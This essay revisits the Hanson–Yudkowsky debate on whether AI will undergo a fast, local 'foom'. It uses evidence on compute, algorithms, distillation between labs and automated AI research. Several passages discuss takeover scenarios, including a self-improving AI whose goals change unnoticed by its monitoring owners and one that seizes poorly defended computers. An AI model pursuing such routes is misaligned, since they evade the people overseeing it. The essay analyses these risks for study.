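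Yudkowsky was also right that AI would come before whole-brain emulation. Hanson guessed on page 26 that emulation would take two to six decades and that hand-coded AI would probably take longer. The start of his range is still more than a year away, but emulation looks about as distant as it did in 2008, while AI systems already do a good deal of skilled work. Both men gave very wide ranges, so this shouldn't change anyone's view much.

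The order matters more for the argument about content. Emulation would copy everything in a human head without anyone having to understand it. At Jane Street, Hanson said that machines were far behind us and would have to inherit what we know. They have since inherited a lot of it through our writing. Hanson had expected emulation instead, but learning from text fits his general point fairly well.

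### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Yudkowsky thought he had evidence that machines might not need this inheritance. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The original AlphaGo had learned from games between human experts and used two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero had a single network and started with only the rules. It played against itself, using the network to guide a search through possible continuations. The search usually found better moves than the network had suggested, so training the network to predict the search's choices made it stronger. The stronger network then guided a better search.

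After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero was better than any human. It became the strongest version of AlphaGo, and it needed only four of Google's specialised chips to play. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted the result as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson on three grounds. First, the program had improved when DeepMind discarded centuries of human Go knowledge. Second, one laboratory had pulled far ahead without relying on a market of companies that supply specialised AI components. Third, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far surpassing all of them in about two years, without any AI redesigning itself.

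He knew the obvious objection that Go is a closed world in which a program can practise against itself endlessly. He answered that people had still needed centuries to learn the game. If Hanson's supporters now wanted to assume that the real world is much harder to learn than Go, he said, they should write this down and watch for evidence against it, because the world would end if it was false.

Hanson had already answered a similar claim about an earlier AlphaGo. He granted on Overcoming Bias that a small, secretive team sometimes makes a discovery that greatly improves one product, but said that such discoveries are rare and that most value comes from many small gains. In 2017 he replied that computer science has long had simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. Foom requires a system that outperforms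 the whole world at a range of tasks about as broad as the economy, and he expected any such system to be a complicated combination of many tools. He admitted that neither view was easy to disprove.

Hanson was right that mastery of one board game is little evidence of how hard it is to master everything else. But a simple design would weaken his reply if it kept getting better at many different tasks without becoming much more complicated. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance could change his view of intelligence.

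Language models were starting to show the breadth that Hanson had found missing in Go. Commenting on Yudkowsky's post some years later, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 beat all sorts of specialised programs using a very simple, off-the-shelf design and a great deal of computing power. But these models also relied on the human knowledge that AlphaGo Zero had done without, because they learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote.

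### Text, chips and algorithms

AI developers now take content very seriously. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that Google's paper on its PaLM 2 language model credits 18 people for work on data, more than it credits for work on architecture. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without human examples, but this was hard to repeat even in other games. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game with hidden information and far more possible actions than Go, needed human games to get started.

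The growth of computing power was a bigger surprise for anyone who had believed Yudkowsky. People usually date the current era of AI to 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest. The general method was old, but AlexNet's developers had worked out how to run a much larger network on graphics chips. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train the most advanced models has since grown about 4.5-fold a year, which is more than three-million-fold in a decade.

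Even the AI projects that use relatively little computing power use an enormous amount by the standards of 2008. The research group Epoch AI compared DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developers had limited access to the best chips, with Meta's Llama 3.1. DeepSeek's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, and Meta's took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power DeepSeek needed, but the run would still have taken more than three centuries on one of its chips.

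In a later discussion quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky replied that the heavy use of computing power was due to the researchers' limitations rather than to a basic fact about computer science. Perhaps someone cleverer could have done it all on a desktop. The record since 2008 can't rule this out, because it covers only how people did build AI. But a forecast about who will build AI first has to allow for how clever actual researchers are.

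Algorithms have also improved a lot, but in a way that doesn't fit either man's view well. One estimate is that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, which seems to match the thousands of small insights that Hanson expected. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the period's main innovations and found that these explained less than a tenfold gain. From other published work, they estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold. Together these explain less than a hundredfold gain, leaving a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

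Most of the rest seems to come from a few changes that help more as models get bigger, above all the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer. Suppose a new method using C units of computing power does as well as an old method using C^1.2 units. The old method then needs C^0.2 times as much computing power, which is 2.5 times as much when C is 100, about 16 times when C is a million, and 100 times when C is ten billion. Only someone with a very large computer therefore gets most of the benefit of the new idea.

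This supports Yudkowsky's view that a single insight can be worth more than a long list of refinements. It also supports Hanson's view that hardware matters a great deal, and it weakens the case for a breakthrough by a small team in a basement, which could have invented the transformer without seeing much benefit from it. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, suggests that much of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from using more computing power.

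MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) provides the strongest evidence that algorithms matter more than this. It estimates that the computing power needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025, compared with about three in the older data. These savings are very large, but they apply to matching what others have already done, and someone usually has to reach that level first with far more hardware. Part of the savings also comes from content, because, as Epoch AI notes, "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for a figure that includes gains from better training data.

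It's also unclear what would happen if AI developers had to stop adding chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says the finding can support either side of the argument about a software intelligence explosion, depending on one's other assumptions. Insights that depend on growing data centres would stop coming without new ones. But AI companies already own huge data centres, so a new idea of this kind could be useful immediately.

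### Byrnes's brain in a box

Steven Byrnes, who works on how to make brain-like AI safe, gives the best recent defence of the original picture, and he doesn't dispute this history. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models need so much data and computing power because they are the wrong kind of AI. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet, and that superintelligence will follow quickly once someone does.

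His main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which consists of roughly a hundred million similar units. Byrnes thinks that together they run one general learning method. The genome is too small to specify anything very complicated, and evolution had little time to change the design after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets. A person can learn to steer a new kind of robot in a few hours, without a research project to adapt the brain to the task. Byrnes expects real general AI to be like this.

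He guesses that training such an AI to human level from scratch would take about one graphics chip from a home gaming computer, a thousand times less computing power than developers were using to train language models in 2022. He also expects this new kind of AI to go from seemingly unimpressive to superintelligent with only 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027* puts the equivalent figure for language models in the millions.

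Byrnes's reason for separating the two kinds of AI explains the second number, which otherwise sounds absurd. A language model quickly reaches roughly human level by imitating human text, and Byrnes expects it to slow down when it runs out of human knowledge to imitate. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaGo Zero did. He points to deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy and created a new sign language together. An AI that could do this would look useless for a long time, because language models would be better at almost everything. By the time it did anything impressive, it would have solved most of the hard problems, and going past human level would take only a little more work.

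Byrnes's scenario produces a foom without recursive self-improvement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of a takeoff as the effort people and AIs put into improving AI, divided by how hard AI is to improve. *AI 2027* predicts that improvement will be hard but that automated researchers will put an enormous amount of effort into it. Byrnes expects improvement to become easy, so ordinary effort would be enough. He thinks AI will go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years or less, possibly in a single training run.

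Critics replied that the new kind of AI would probably work badly before it worked well. Its early versions would waste computing power, so they would first become useful in large data centres, where developers could combine them with language models. On this view, some company would have a system that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Evolution also works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain may contain twenty separate innovations, and researchers who had found six of them would already have something worth using.

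A simple core algorithm doesn't guarantee fast progress either. A short guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but getting from that core to today's models took thousands of people years of work. Byrnes would say that this is peculiar to language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he examines estimates of how fast their algorithms improve and argues that any long series of gains comes from the models' dependence on data and computing power, which brain-like AI wouldn't share. He may be right, but his claim about brain-like AI can't be tested yet because nobody has the algorithm for it.

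He reasonably asks his critics what would make progress gradual. Something would have to slow it down after the new AI becomes impressive but before it becomes superintelligent, and he can't see what that would be. The most plausible answer is that early algorithms will be inefficient. How long they would stay that way depends on details of the brain that are still unknown, and the size of the genome isn't enough evidence for estimates as low as 0 to 30 person-years.

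### The Riemann hypothesis

Another objection to Byrnes is that if a much better kind of AI were possible, someone would have found it by now. He answered with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize. He wrote that even billions of dollars might not have been enough to produce a proof, and that the proof might still turn out to be short and elegant.

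In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to try. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), the model failed but improved a long-standing result on a related problem. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that this took a day and a half and about 60 copies of the model working together. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day.

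Byrnes's original point still holds. Generations of brilliant people missed the proof even though it had always been possible in principle, and researchers could be missing a simple core of intelligence in the same way.

Hanson's expectations of language models look much weaker. He thought they would remain research tools, like search engines, and that imitation would hold them near the level of existing human knowledge. In mathematics, at least, a language model has gone beyond what any human knew. Alpöge wrote that he chose the approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end.

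Mathematics does resemble Go in one important way, since a computer can check whether an answer is right and a model can learn from its own attempts. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, responded that the same methods should work for anything people can definitely test, including improvements to AI. Byrnes's standard for general AI is a system that can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. There is no proof checker for that, and we can learn little from the Riemann proof about when it will happen.

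The proof isn't evidence for insight over content either. It extends an older argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, and Alpöge was astonished by how much existing mathematics it needed. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), is already 265 pages long and still incomplete. A version of the computer proof with only about 76,000 lines appeared within five days, so most of the original length was unnecessary. The proof contains striking new ideas, but they came from a model that had already been trained on a large part of the mathematical literature.

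If language models can find what mathematicians missed for 167 years, they may also find Byrnes's simple core. Byrnes doubts they will, and says he wouldn't much care if they did, because the danger he worries about begins once the new AI exists. But it would matter a lot for the insight claim, because the discovery would come from a large company with many chips and thousands of AI researchers, and a small team would have no special advantage in making it.

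On the evidence so far, Hanson was closer to the truth about what it takes to build powerful AI, although he backed the wrong project in Cyc and underestimated how far one simple design could go. A few insights mattered enormously, but they achieved little until they were combined with huge data centres and much of what people have written. Yudkowsky's stronger claim now depends on there being an algorithm like the one Byrnes describes. The most convincing evidence for it would be a program trained from scratch on an ordinary computer that does intellectual work language models can't. If Byrnes is right about the rest, that evidence might arrive only weeks before superintelligence.

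## Whether one project's improvements spread to its rivals

Fast growth leaves one project far ahead if its better ways of building AI don't soon reach its rivals, but if they do, the rivals grow fast too, as in Hanson's collective foom. Whether a foom is local therefore depends on spillover, meaning how much of one project's improvements reaches its rivals and how quickly.

A few secrets that rivals never learn could eventually give a company a larger advantage than a delay in copying all its improvements. Suppose one company makes its AI ten times as efficient every year, while its rivals discover nothing and only copy. If they copy everything after three months, the company stays about 1.8 times as efficient as they are. Now suppose they copy most improvements immediately but never learn the secrets behind a fifth of the company's progress, measured in doublings. Its advantage is about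 1.6-fold after one year, fourfold after three years and tenfold after five.

### The dispute over sharing

In Hanson and Yudkowsky's collected debate (pp. 278–280), Yudkowsky argued that AIs would find it hard to share what they had learned. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it and builds further ideas on that concept, so their thoughts are effectively in different languages. He thought this would hamper sharing even between AIs with identical source code, and much more between AIs with different designs. The AI of 2008 seemed to support this. A programmer could get a database of old chess games, but not ready-made chess knowledge to plug into a new program. It was easier to have the new program learn again from the raw examples.

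Yudkowsky thought the same barriers applied to code. An AI could rewrite itself far more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with a different design, so its rivals wouldn't get its improvements or the further ones they made possible. He allowed that general insights might spread, but only among AIs sophisticated enough to do AI theory, and he didn't expect many of those to exist before one of them took off.

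Hanson replied three days later (pp. 339–341) that almost every new technology begins in a confusing variety of forms, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes. Once people learn what works, most settle on one basic design and compete over small variations, and those who stick with odd standards become marginal. He thought AI projects were incompatible because visionaries ran them, and that commercial developers would try much harder to match each other's standards.

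Three weeks earlier, Hanson had listed factors that affect how far the best competitor in a field outperforms the rest (pp. 12–14). Unequal resources and reliance on a few crucial design choices widen the gap, while leaks and shared standards narrow it. The first successful form of life seems to have eliminated all others, but the first farmers and industrialists did not eliminate their rivals. Hanson attributed this difference mainly to information leaking more easily by then. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list but wanted to add the variety of the competitors' designs, which he expected to be large.

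Hanson concluded that if AI designs stayed as incompatible as they were in 2008, one project's improvements would not spread to its rivals. He said that anyone who expected designs to become more compatible had to make the case. Over the next fifteen years, AI developers made their designs more compatible, which supports his argument against local foom.

### How improvements spread

Google got no lasting lead from the transformer, though nearly all leading language models now use some version of it. Eight Google researchers published the design in 2017, OpenAI used it for its first GPT model a year later, and by 2023 all eight had left Google.

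*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* sides with Hanson on both parts of the dispute. An improvement to the transformer helps with speech and images as well as text, and developers routinely reuse what one network has learned in another. They can also average the weights (the numbers a network learns in training) of two differently adjusted versions of an image generator and get a sensible mixture of the two.

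Simply averaging the weights of networks trained separately from scratch usually fails, because the networks store similar knowledge in different places. Yudkowsky was right about this, but an AI doesn't need access to another's internal workings if it can learn from the other's text. English turned out to be good enough for sharing knowledge, though he thought it would take a specially designed language.

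This is why distillation works. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects its answers and any visible reasoning, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The weaker model can quickly pick up what the stronger model's makers found by long trial and error, even if the two models have quite different designs. However, imitation alone seldom makes a model better than the one it imitates, and the developer doesn't learn from it how the stronger model was trained.

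In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models by extracting billions of words and word fragments from them, in breach of their makers' terms. The agencies said distillation was the core of the six companies' strategy and greatly shortened their development times. They also said Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global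 Times*.

Neither government really disputes that Chinese companies train their models on the output of American ones. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes increasingly sophisticated ways of doing so. It is less clear how much of China's progress this explains. The agencies' account is careless in places. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. The question of locality depends on how well the practice works, whether or not it is fair.

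Keeping methods secret has had mixed results. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The company didn't publish the training method in detail and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, which *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts 130 days behind the first closed model with an equally good score. DeepSeek also published a paper explaining how it had trained R1, so a method that OpenAI had kept to itself became public within five months. DeepSeek may have rediscovered much of it, learned from American models' outputs, or both. It also knew from o1 that such a model could be built.

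Ideas also spread when employees change companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Meta hired several researchers from its rivals in 2025. Departing employees can't lawfully take code with them, but they remember which approaches worked and which failed. California, where many of these companies are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements not to work for a competitor.

The most complete way to share a model is to publish its weights. Anyone with enough chips can then run the model, study it and train it further. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable models with downloadable weights and found that none came with the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A rival that downloads such a model has caught up with its makers for the moment, but it still has to work out how to build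 the next one.

### How far behind the followers are

The largest American AI companies are close together in capability. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best models released by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta between February and April 2026 all scored between 155 and 160. The uncertainty on each score is more than ten points wide, so their order is uncertain. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points this year, or about four months. At that rate, the spread among the four companies is roughly two months.

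Raschka measures the open-weight lag more directly. For each major release, he finds the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score on another combined index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The figure therefore depends a good deal on when someone measures it. The lags for the other releases he singles out range from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 to 175 days for Amazon's Ergo in December 2026, with no obvious trend.

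Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with secret ones.

| Source | Comparison | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
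| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks matters because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, and a model that has learned mainly by imitation may do worse on unfamiliar work. The followers are probably further behind in practice than the most quoted figures suggest, though even ten months is short by the standards of most industries.

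The open-weight lag is also a reasonable guide to the gap between the United States and China, because the strongest Chinese models have mostly been open. On 20 April 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6, and Alibaba released a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max without its weights. Epoch AI scored them at about 152 and 150, which is well within the margin of error. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, which is why the best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one.

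None of this looks much like the world Yudkowsky described in 2008, where each project's gains were useless to the others. It also doesn't quite match Hanson's picture of trade and shared standards, since much of the sharing happens because companies can't prevent it, though Hanson had counted on leaks as well as trade.

### What keeps a lead inside one company

Every lag in the table starts on the day a closed model became public, but the company that made the model had it earlier, sometimes much earlier. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking, and it did not launch a model of the same class for general use until June. The company also used an unreleased version of Claude for its first attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August. Raschka warns that laboratories' private models may have reached the scores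 he uses before the public models did. If a leader withholds its best model for three months and a follower releases its own at once, a measured lag of three months is really a lag of six.

Outsiders can't distil a model they can't use. Companies can also make distillation harder without withholding the model. The NSA, CISA and FBI advised them to look for suspicious accounts, pool what they find and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A business can't do too much of this, because honest customers need good answers and their money pays for the chips. A company that must spend billions on each new model can't easily hoard its improvements the way Hanson's imaginary UberTool did, unless its investors are extraordinarily patient.

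Selling AI also gives the seller user feedback that its rivals can't copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a forecast from a newsletter about AI research, suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training their models directly on this feedback. Each improvement would attract more users, who would provide more feedback. A rival that downloads someone else's weights doesn't get the feedback that users give after release. This may be the most ordinary reason for improvements to stay with one project, since many internet companies have grown in the same way.

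Companies have also become more secretive about research. Anthropic redacted METR's best evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers, which makes sense only if such methods would be useful elsewhere. Such secrecy is therefore evidence that improvements transfer easily, but it is also the main way a company could stop them from spreading.

Any number of competitors can in principle use the same good design, but they can't use the same chip at the same time. Yudkowsky made this point in a comment on Hanson's list, adding that an AI that seizes the internet's poorly defended computers might then defend them against other AIs (Hanson and Yudkowsky, p. 17). Companies have so far bought their computers instead of seizing them, but this also leaves fewer for everyone else.

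Chips are distributed very unequally. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect export controls to stop Huawei from catching up by 2030, although its products should improve a lot. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite photographs of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres could hold the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, and they expect the Chinese site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

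Yet the best Chinese model is only about three months behind. Part of the reason is that Chinese companies also have Nvidia chips and rent more abroad, so Huawei's output understates what they can use. But the main reason is probably that matching an existing model takes less computation than being first to reach its level. In Epoch AI's figures, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 about five and a half months after it, with roughly a tenth of the training computation. Epoch marks its estimate for GPT-5 as speculative, so the ratio could be well off, but it fits the evidence that the computation needed to match an existing level of ability falls very quickly.

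A rival that can imitate the leader cheaply can stay close, but imitation alone doesn't give it the means to overtake. If the leader's next advance is useful only in a very large data centre, a rival could understand it fully and still fall further behind because it lacks the hardware. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that chip controls and the campaign against distillation could put Chinese models as much as nine months behind. If that happens, it will show how much Chinese models have relied on access to American chips and models to keep up.

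### When AI does the research

Improvements now spread between companies mostly through people, and automating research would take some of those people out of the process. AIs that do research don't leave to join a competitor or discuss promising results with friends who work there. If AIs did nearly all of a company's research, only a few employees might know the important methods, and each would probably understand them in less detail. The discoveries might also be harder for rivals to use if they were thousands of small changes suited to one company's software and chips rather than a single general idea that fits in a paper.

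Automated research could revive Yudkowsky's original argument. Human researchers settled on similar designs partly because they read the same papers and use the same tools. AIs doing research in secret might take each company's models in a different direction, and after a few generations an improvement that helped one company could be useless to another. Distillation would still work across different designs, but only for companies with access to a rival's outputs.

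On the other hand, the followers would have automated researchers too. A rival whose AI was four months behind could still put thousands of copies to work on the same problems, with published models to study and some idea of what was possible. Several groups often have the same good idea at about the same time, and this should happen more often if they all use similar AIs trained on the same scientific literature.

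Rivals can also use the leader's own AI. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese company MiniMax distilled American models and also used Anthropic's Claude Code to write and analyse software for its own work. This is a more direct kind of spillover than Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed. When a company sells an AI that is good at AI research, each customer gets part of the feedback loop, and a competitor can improve its models without learning how the leader made its own. Someone who stole the weights of an automated researcher would gain even more, because they could run enough copies to form a whole research staff if they had the chips.

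How far improvements spread will probably depend most on whether the leading companies keep selling the models that do their research, and on how long they use them privately first. If a company sells its best model within weeks of finishing it, its rivals can use it too and learn from its answers. If the company holds the model back for six months, its rivals can do neither during the months when the model would be doing the most to improve its successor.

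The public record shows no sign of a longer lag yet. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days was the shortest among the releases Raschka singles out, and it came in the same autumn in which METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. But that record leaves out models that companies never release. A better warning would be a growing delay between when a laboratory starts using a model for its own research and when anyone else can use it. Companies could publish both dates without revealing how they built their models.

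## How Hanson and Yudkowsky read progress in language models

Hanson and Yudkowsky each think his own 2008 position has held up well against the evidence from language models. Hanson noticed that these models didn't improve themselves and that no company's model was far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky noticed that one fairly simple program could do a very wide range of things. Both observations were correct when they made them, so they mostly disagree about which one matters more.

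### Hanson's reading

Before ChatGPT appeared, Hanson thought it was too early to put much effort into AI risk. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that people would know more about the problem later, so spending resources on it now required a compelling reason to hurry. Hanson (2022) similarly argued in *Foom update* that people have usually waited for concrete examples of a new invention before working out how to control it. Someone in the year 1000, for example, couldn't have done much useful thinking about how to control cars or international courts.

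Foom would be a compelling reason to hurry, because nobody could study the dangerous version first. Hanson therefore asked whether the AI systems of 2022 looked like the beginning of foom. He granted that they had simple designs, did well on an impressively wide range of tasks, and suggested a substantial role for architecture, though perhaps no larger than in earlier AI. But he said that they did essentially nothing to improve themselves, that developers had kept each system's values simple and separate from the rest of it, and that the best systems weren't much better than the second and third best. He called all this weak evidence, because he thought AI with broader and greater abilities than ours was still a long way off.

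In its first stage of training, a language model gets credit only for predicting the next word, and the rule that gives the credit is a short piece of code that the network can't edit. In that sense its values are simple and separate, as Hanson observed. Yudkowsky would answer that the network's goals aren't the same as the rule, since a simple rule can produce a network with goals that nobody wrote down. Hanson's observation is a reason to doubt that an AI's values will drift as it rewrites itself, but it doesn't show that the values were right to begin with.

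In *AI risk, again* (March 2023), Hanson responded to people on Twitter who said that releasing models like ChatGPT was irresponsible because such a system might have killed everyone. He thought chatbots were especially unlike the self-improving agents that worried these critics. A chatbot of that time answered a question and stopped. It had no projects of its own between conversations, and its makers decided when to train the next version.

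Hanson set out his reasons more fully that spring in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023). He reported that most of the Twitter followers who answered his poll feared foom more than anything else on his list. He objected that the scenario needs too many unusual things to happen together. An AI has to find a way of improving itself that is far faster than any earlier method and keeps working across many tasks and many orders of magnitude. It also has to turn from a tool into an agent, and its goals have to change radically without its owners noticing, even though they test and monitor a very profitable product. He put the probability of the whole scenario at much less than one percent.

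One reader replied that many who chose that answer probably had slower scenarios in mind, without foom. If so, Hanson was refuting a narrower fear than the one his followers held. Another reader complained that Hanson saw AIs either as tools under their owners' control or as beings with interests of their own. This reader was more worried about something in between, such as a military AI that is good enough to act on a vague order in a crisis but doesn't understand what the people who gave the order would have refused to do.

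Some items on Hanson's list have held up better than others. It is no mystery why language models became agents, since companies trained them to act because customers would pay for it. They are also about as broad as any technology has ever been. Hanson did better on secrecy, since rivals have usually matched each new model within months. His 2022 observation about self-improvement has held up worst, now that AI does a good deal of Anthropic's research and development. AI's contribution to its own improvement is no longer close to nothing, though people still decide what to train, so this isn't the lone program rewriting itself that Hanson had in mind.

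Hanson's advice to wait for concrete examples is now a reason to stop waiting, because there are plenty of them. He can still argue that today's models are the wrong examples, but that gets harder as models do more of the work of building their successors.

### What would change Hanson's mind

In a 2024 debate with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, Hanson said the most relevant number for him was the share of jobs that AI can do more cheaply than people. Extrapolating from that share, he thought AI might need a hundred years to reach human level, and he found it "not at all crazy" that people would still be better at some jobs in 2100.

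Shapira preferred to watch how many kinds of goals AI can achieve and how well it achieves them. For example, self-driving cars had replaced few drivers but could already handle San Francisco. Hanson replied that before tracking anything else, he would need a theory of what was about to happen and a reason to believe it. So a rapid rise in AI's share of jobs would change his mind. A theory that had already made successful predictions might too, as might the big, lumpy innovations he had mentioned in 2019.

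The jobs measure suits Hanson's forecast, in which AI spreads through the whole economy, but it would give very little warning of a local foom. Suppose AI does 3% of the world's paid work and that share doubles every two years. AI would then do nearly all paid work in about ten years. Now suppose that in the third year one company automates all its AI research, an event Yudkowsky would consider the most important in history. If 5,000 of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers used to do that research, automating it would raise AI's share by little more than 0.0001 percentage points.

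Shapira made a similar complaint when he looked back on the debate. He wrote that the data proving a foom might all arrive within a year, a month or a day, so people have to understand the mechanism beforehand. Hanson's demand for a tested theory is a fair answer up to a point, because anyone can invent a mechanism for an event that leaves no evidence until it is too late. But some steps in this mechanism do leave earlier evidence. METR's measurement of Anthropic's speed-up, which is not about jobs, is the kind of evidence someone with Hanson's standards should want.

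They also disagreed about why growth speeds up. Hanson said that growth comes from inventing things and spreading them, and that spreading usually matters more. Shapira answered that a giant AI wouldn't have to wait for inventions to spread, because one part of it could pass an idea to another in less than a millisecond. Language models work a bit like this, since every copy of a model starts with whatever the model learned in training. However, that removes the delay only inside one company's AI. Hospitals and factories still have to adopt whatever it invents, and rival companies have millions of copies of their own models too.

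### Yudkowsky's reading

Yudkowsky was more confident that events had favoured him. In late 2021, in a discussion with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects smoother progress, he wrote that he "came off better than Robin Hanson" when the debate is compared with later history. He thought AlphaGo had surprised people with Hanson's outlook, and that they could always find a smooth trend to fit the surprise afterwards.

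In the same discussion, Yudkowsky praised Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, for predicting that simply making networks bigger would keep working and lead to GPT-2 and GPT-3. The praise was generous, but it also shows the limits of Yudkowsky's own claim, because language models succeeded through a bet on scale that he doesn't claim to have made.

Yudkowsky's claim is about generality. Talking with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, he recalled an argument he had made to Hanson. People have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and yet they design cars, so the same machinery must serve for tasks that evolution never prepared us for. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson expected developers to train AIs separately in many domains, with little carrying over from one to the next. GPT-3 then learned to translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic just by predicting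 text. Yudkowsky concluded that, on the line between his position and Hanson's, the truth lay "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", because GPT-3 had generalised further than he had told Hanson even more complicated designs would.

Language models surprised Yudkowsky too. In September 2021 he told Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had described to Hanson. The two of them fitted this into his theory by picturing a slide that leads to an edge and then a fall. On the slide, developers get more ability by adding computing power and training time. Past the edge is the fall, where an AI can improve itself all the way to superintelligence. Yudkowsky was confident that an AI well above the mathematician John von Neumann's level would be over the edge if it could read its own source code and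 try out changes on copies of itself. He thought, with less confidence, that the edge might be much lower. He also said that his theory didn't strongly predict how fast an AI would go down the slide.

This version is compatible with many years of steadily improving language models, but equally with a foom next month from a model less clever than a person. Christiano found this frustrating and offered to bet on almost anything. Yudkowsky described his story as business as usual until the world suddenly starts to end, and agreed that he and Christiano would both forecast the next few years by extending straight lines. If that is right, we can't learn much from the years before the edge about whether there is one. Yudkowsky can still count GPT-3 as a point against Hanson, but only if the two of them had made different forecasts about something like it.

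Yudkowsky blamed the huge growth in computing power used for AI on researchers' limits. He added that such limits tend to last, so if powerful AI came soon, it would probably also take huge amounts of computing power. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* asks why, if algorithms matter most, he later called for an international ban on large clusters of chips, which would push researchers to look for better algorithms. The two positions are compatible, because if researchers aren't clever enough to manage without the chips, taking the chips away should slow them down, at least for a while.

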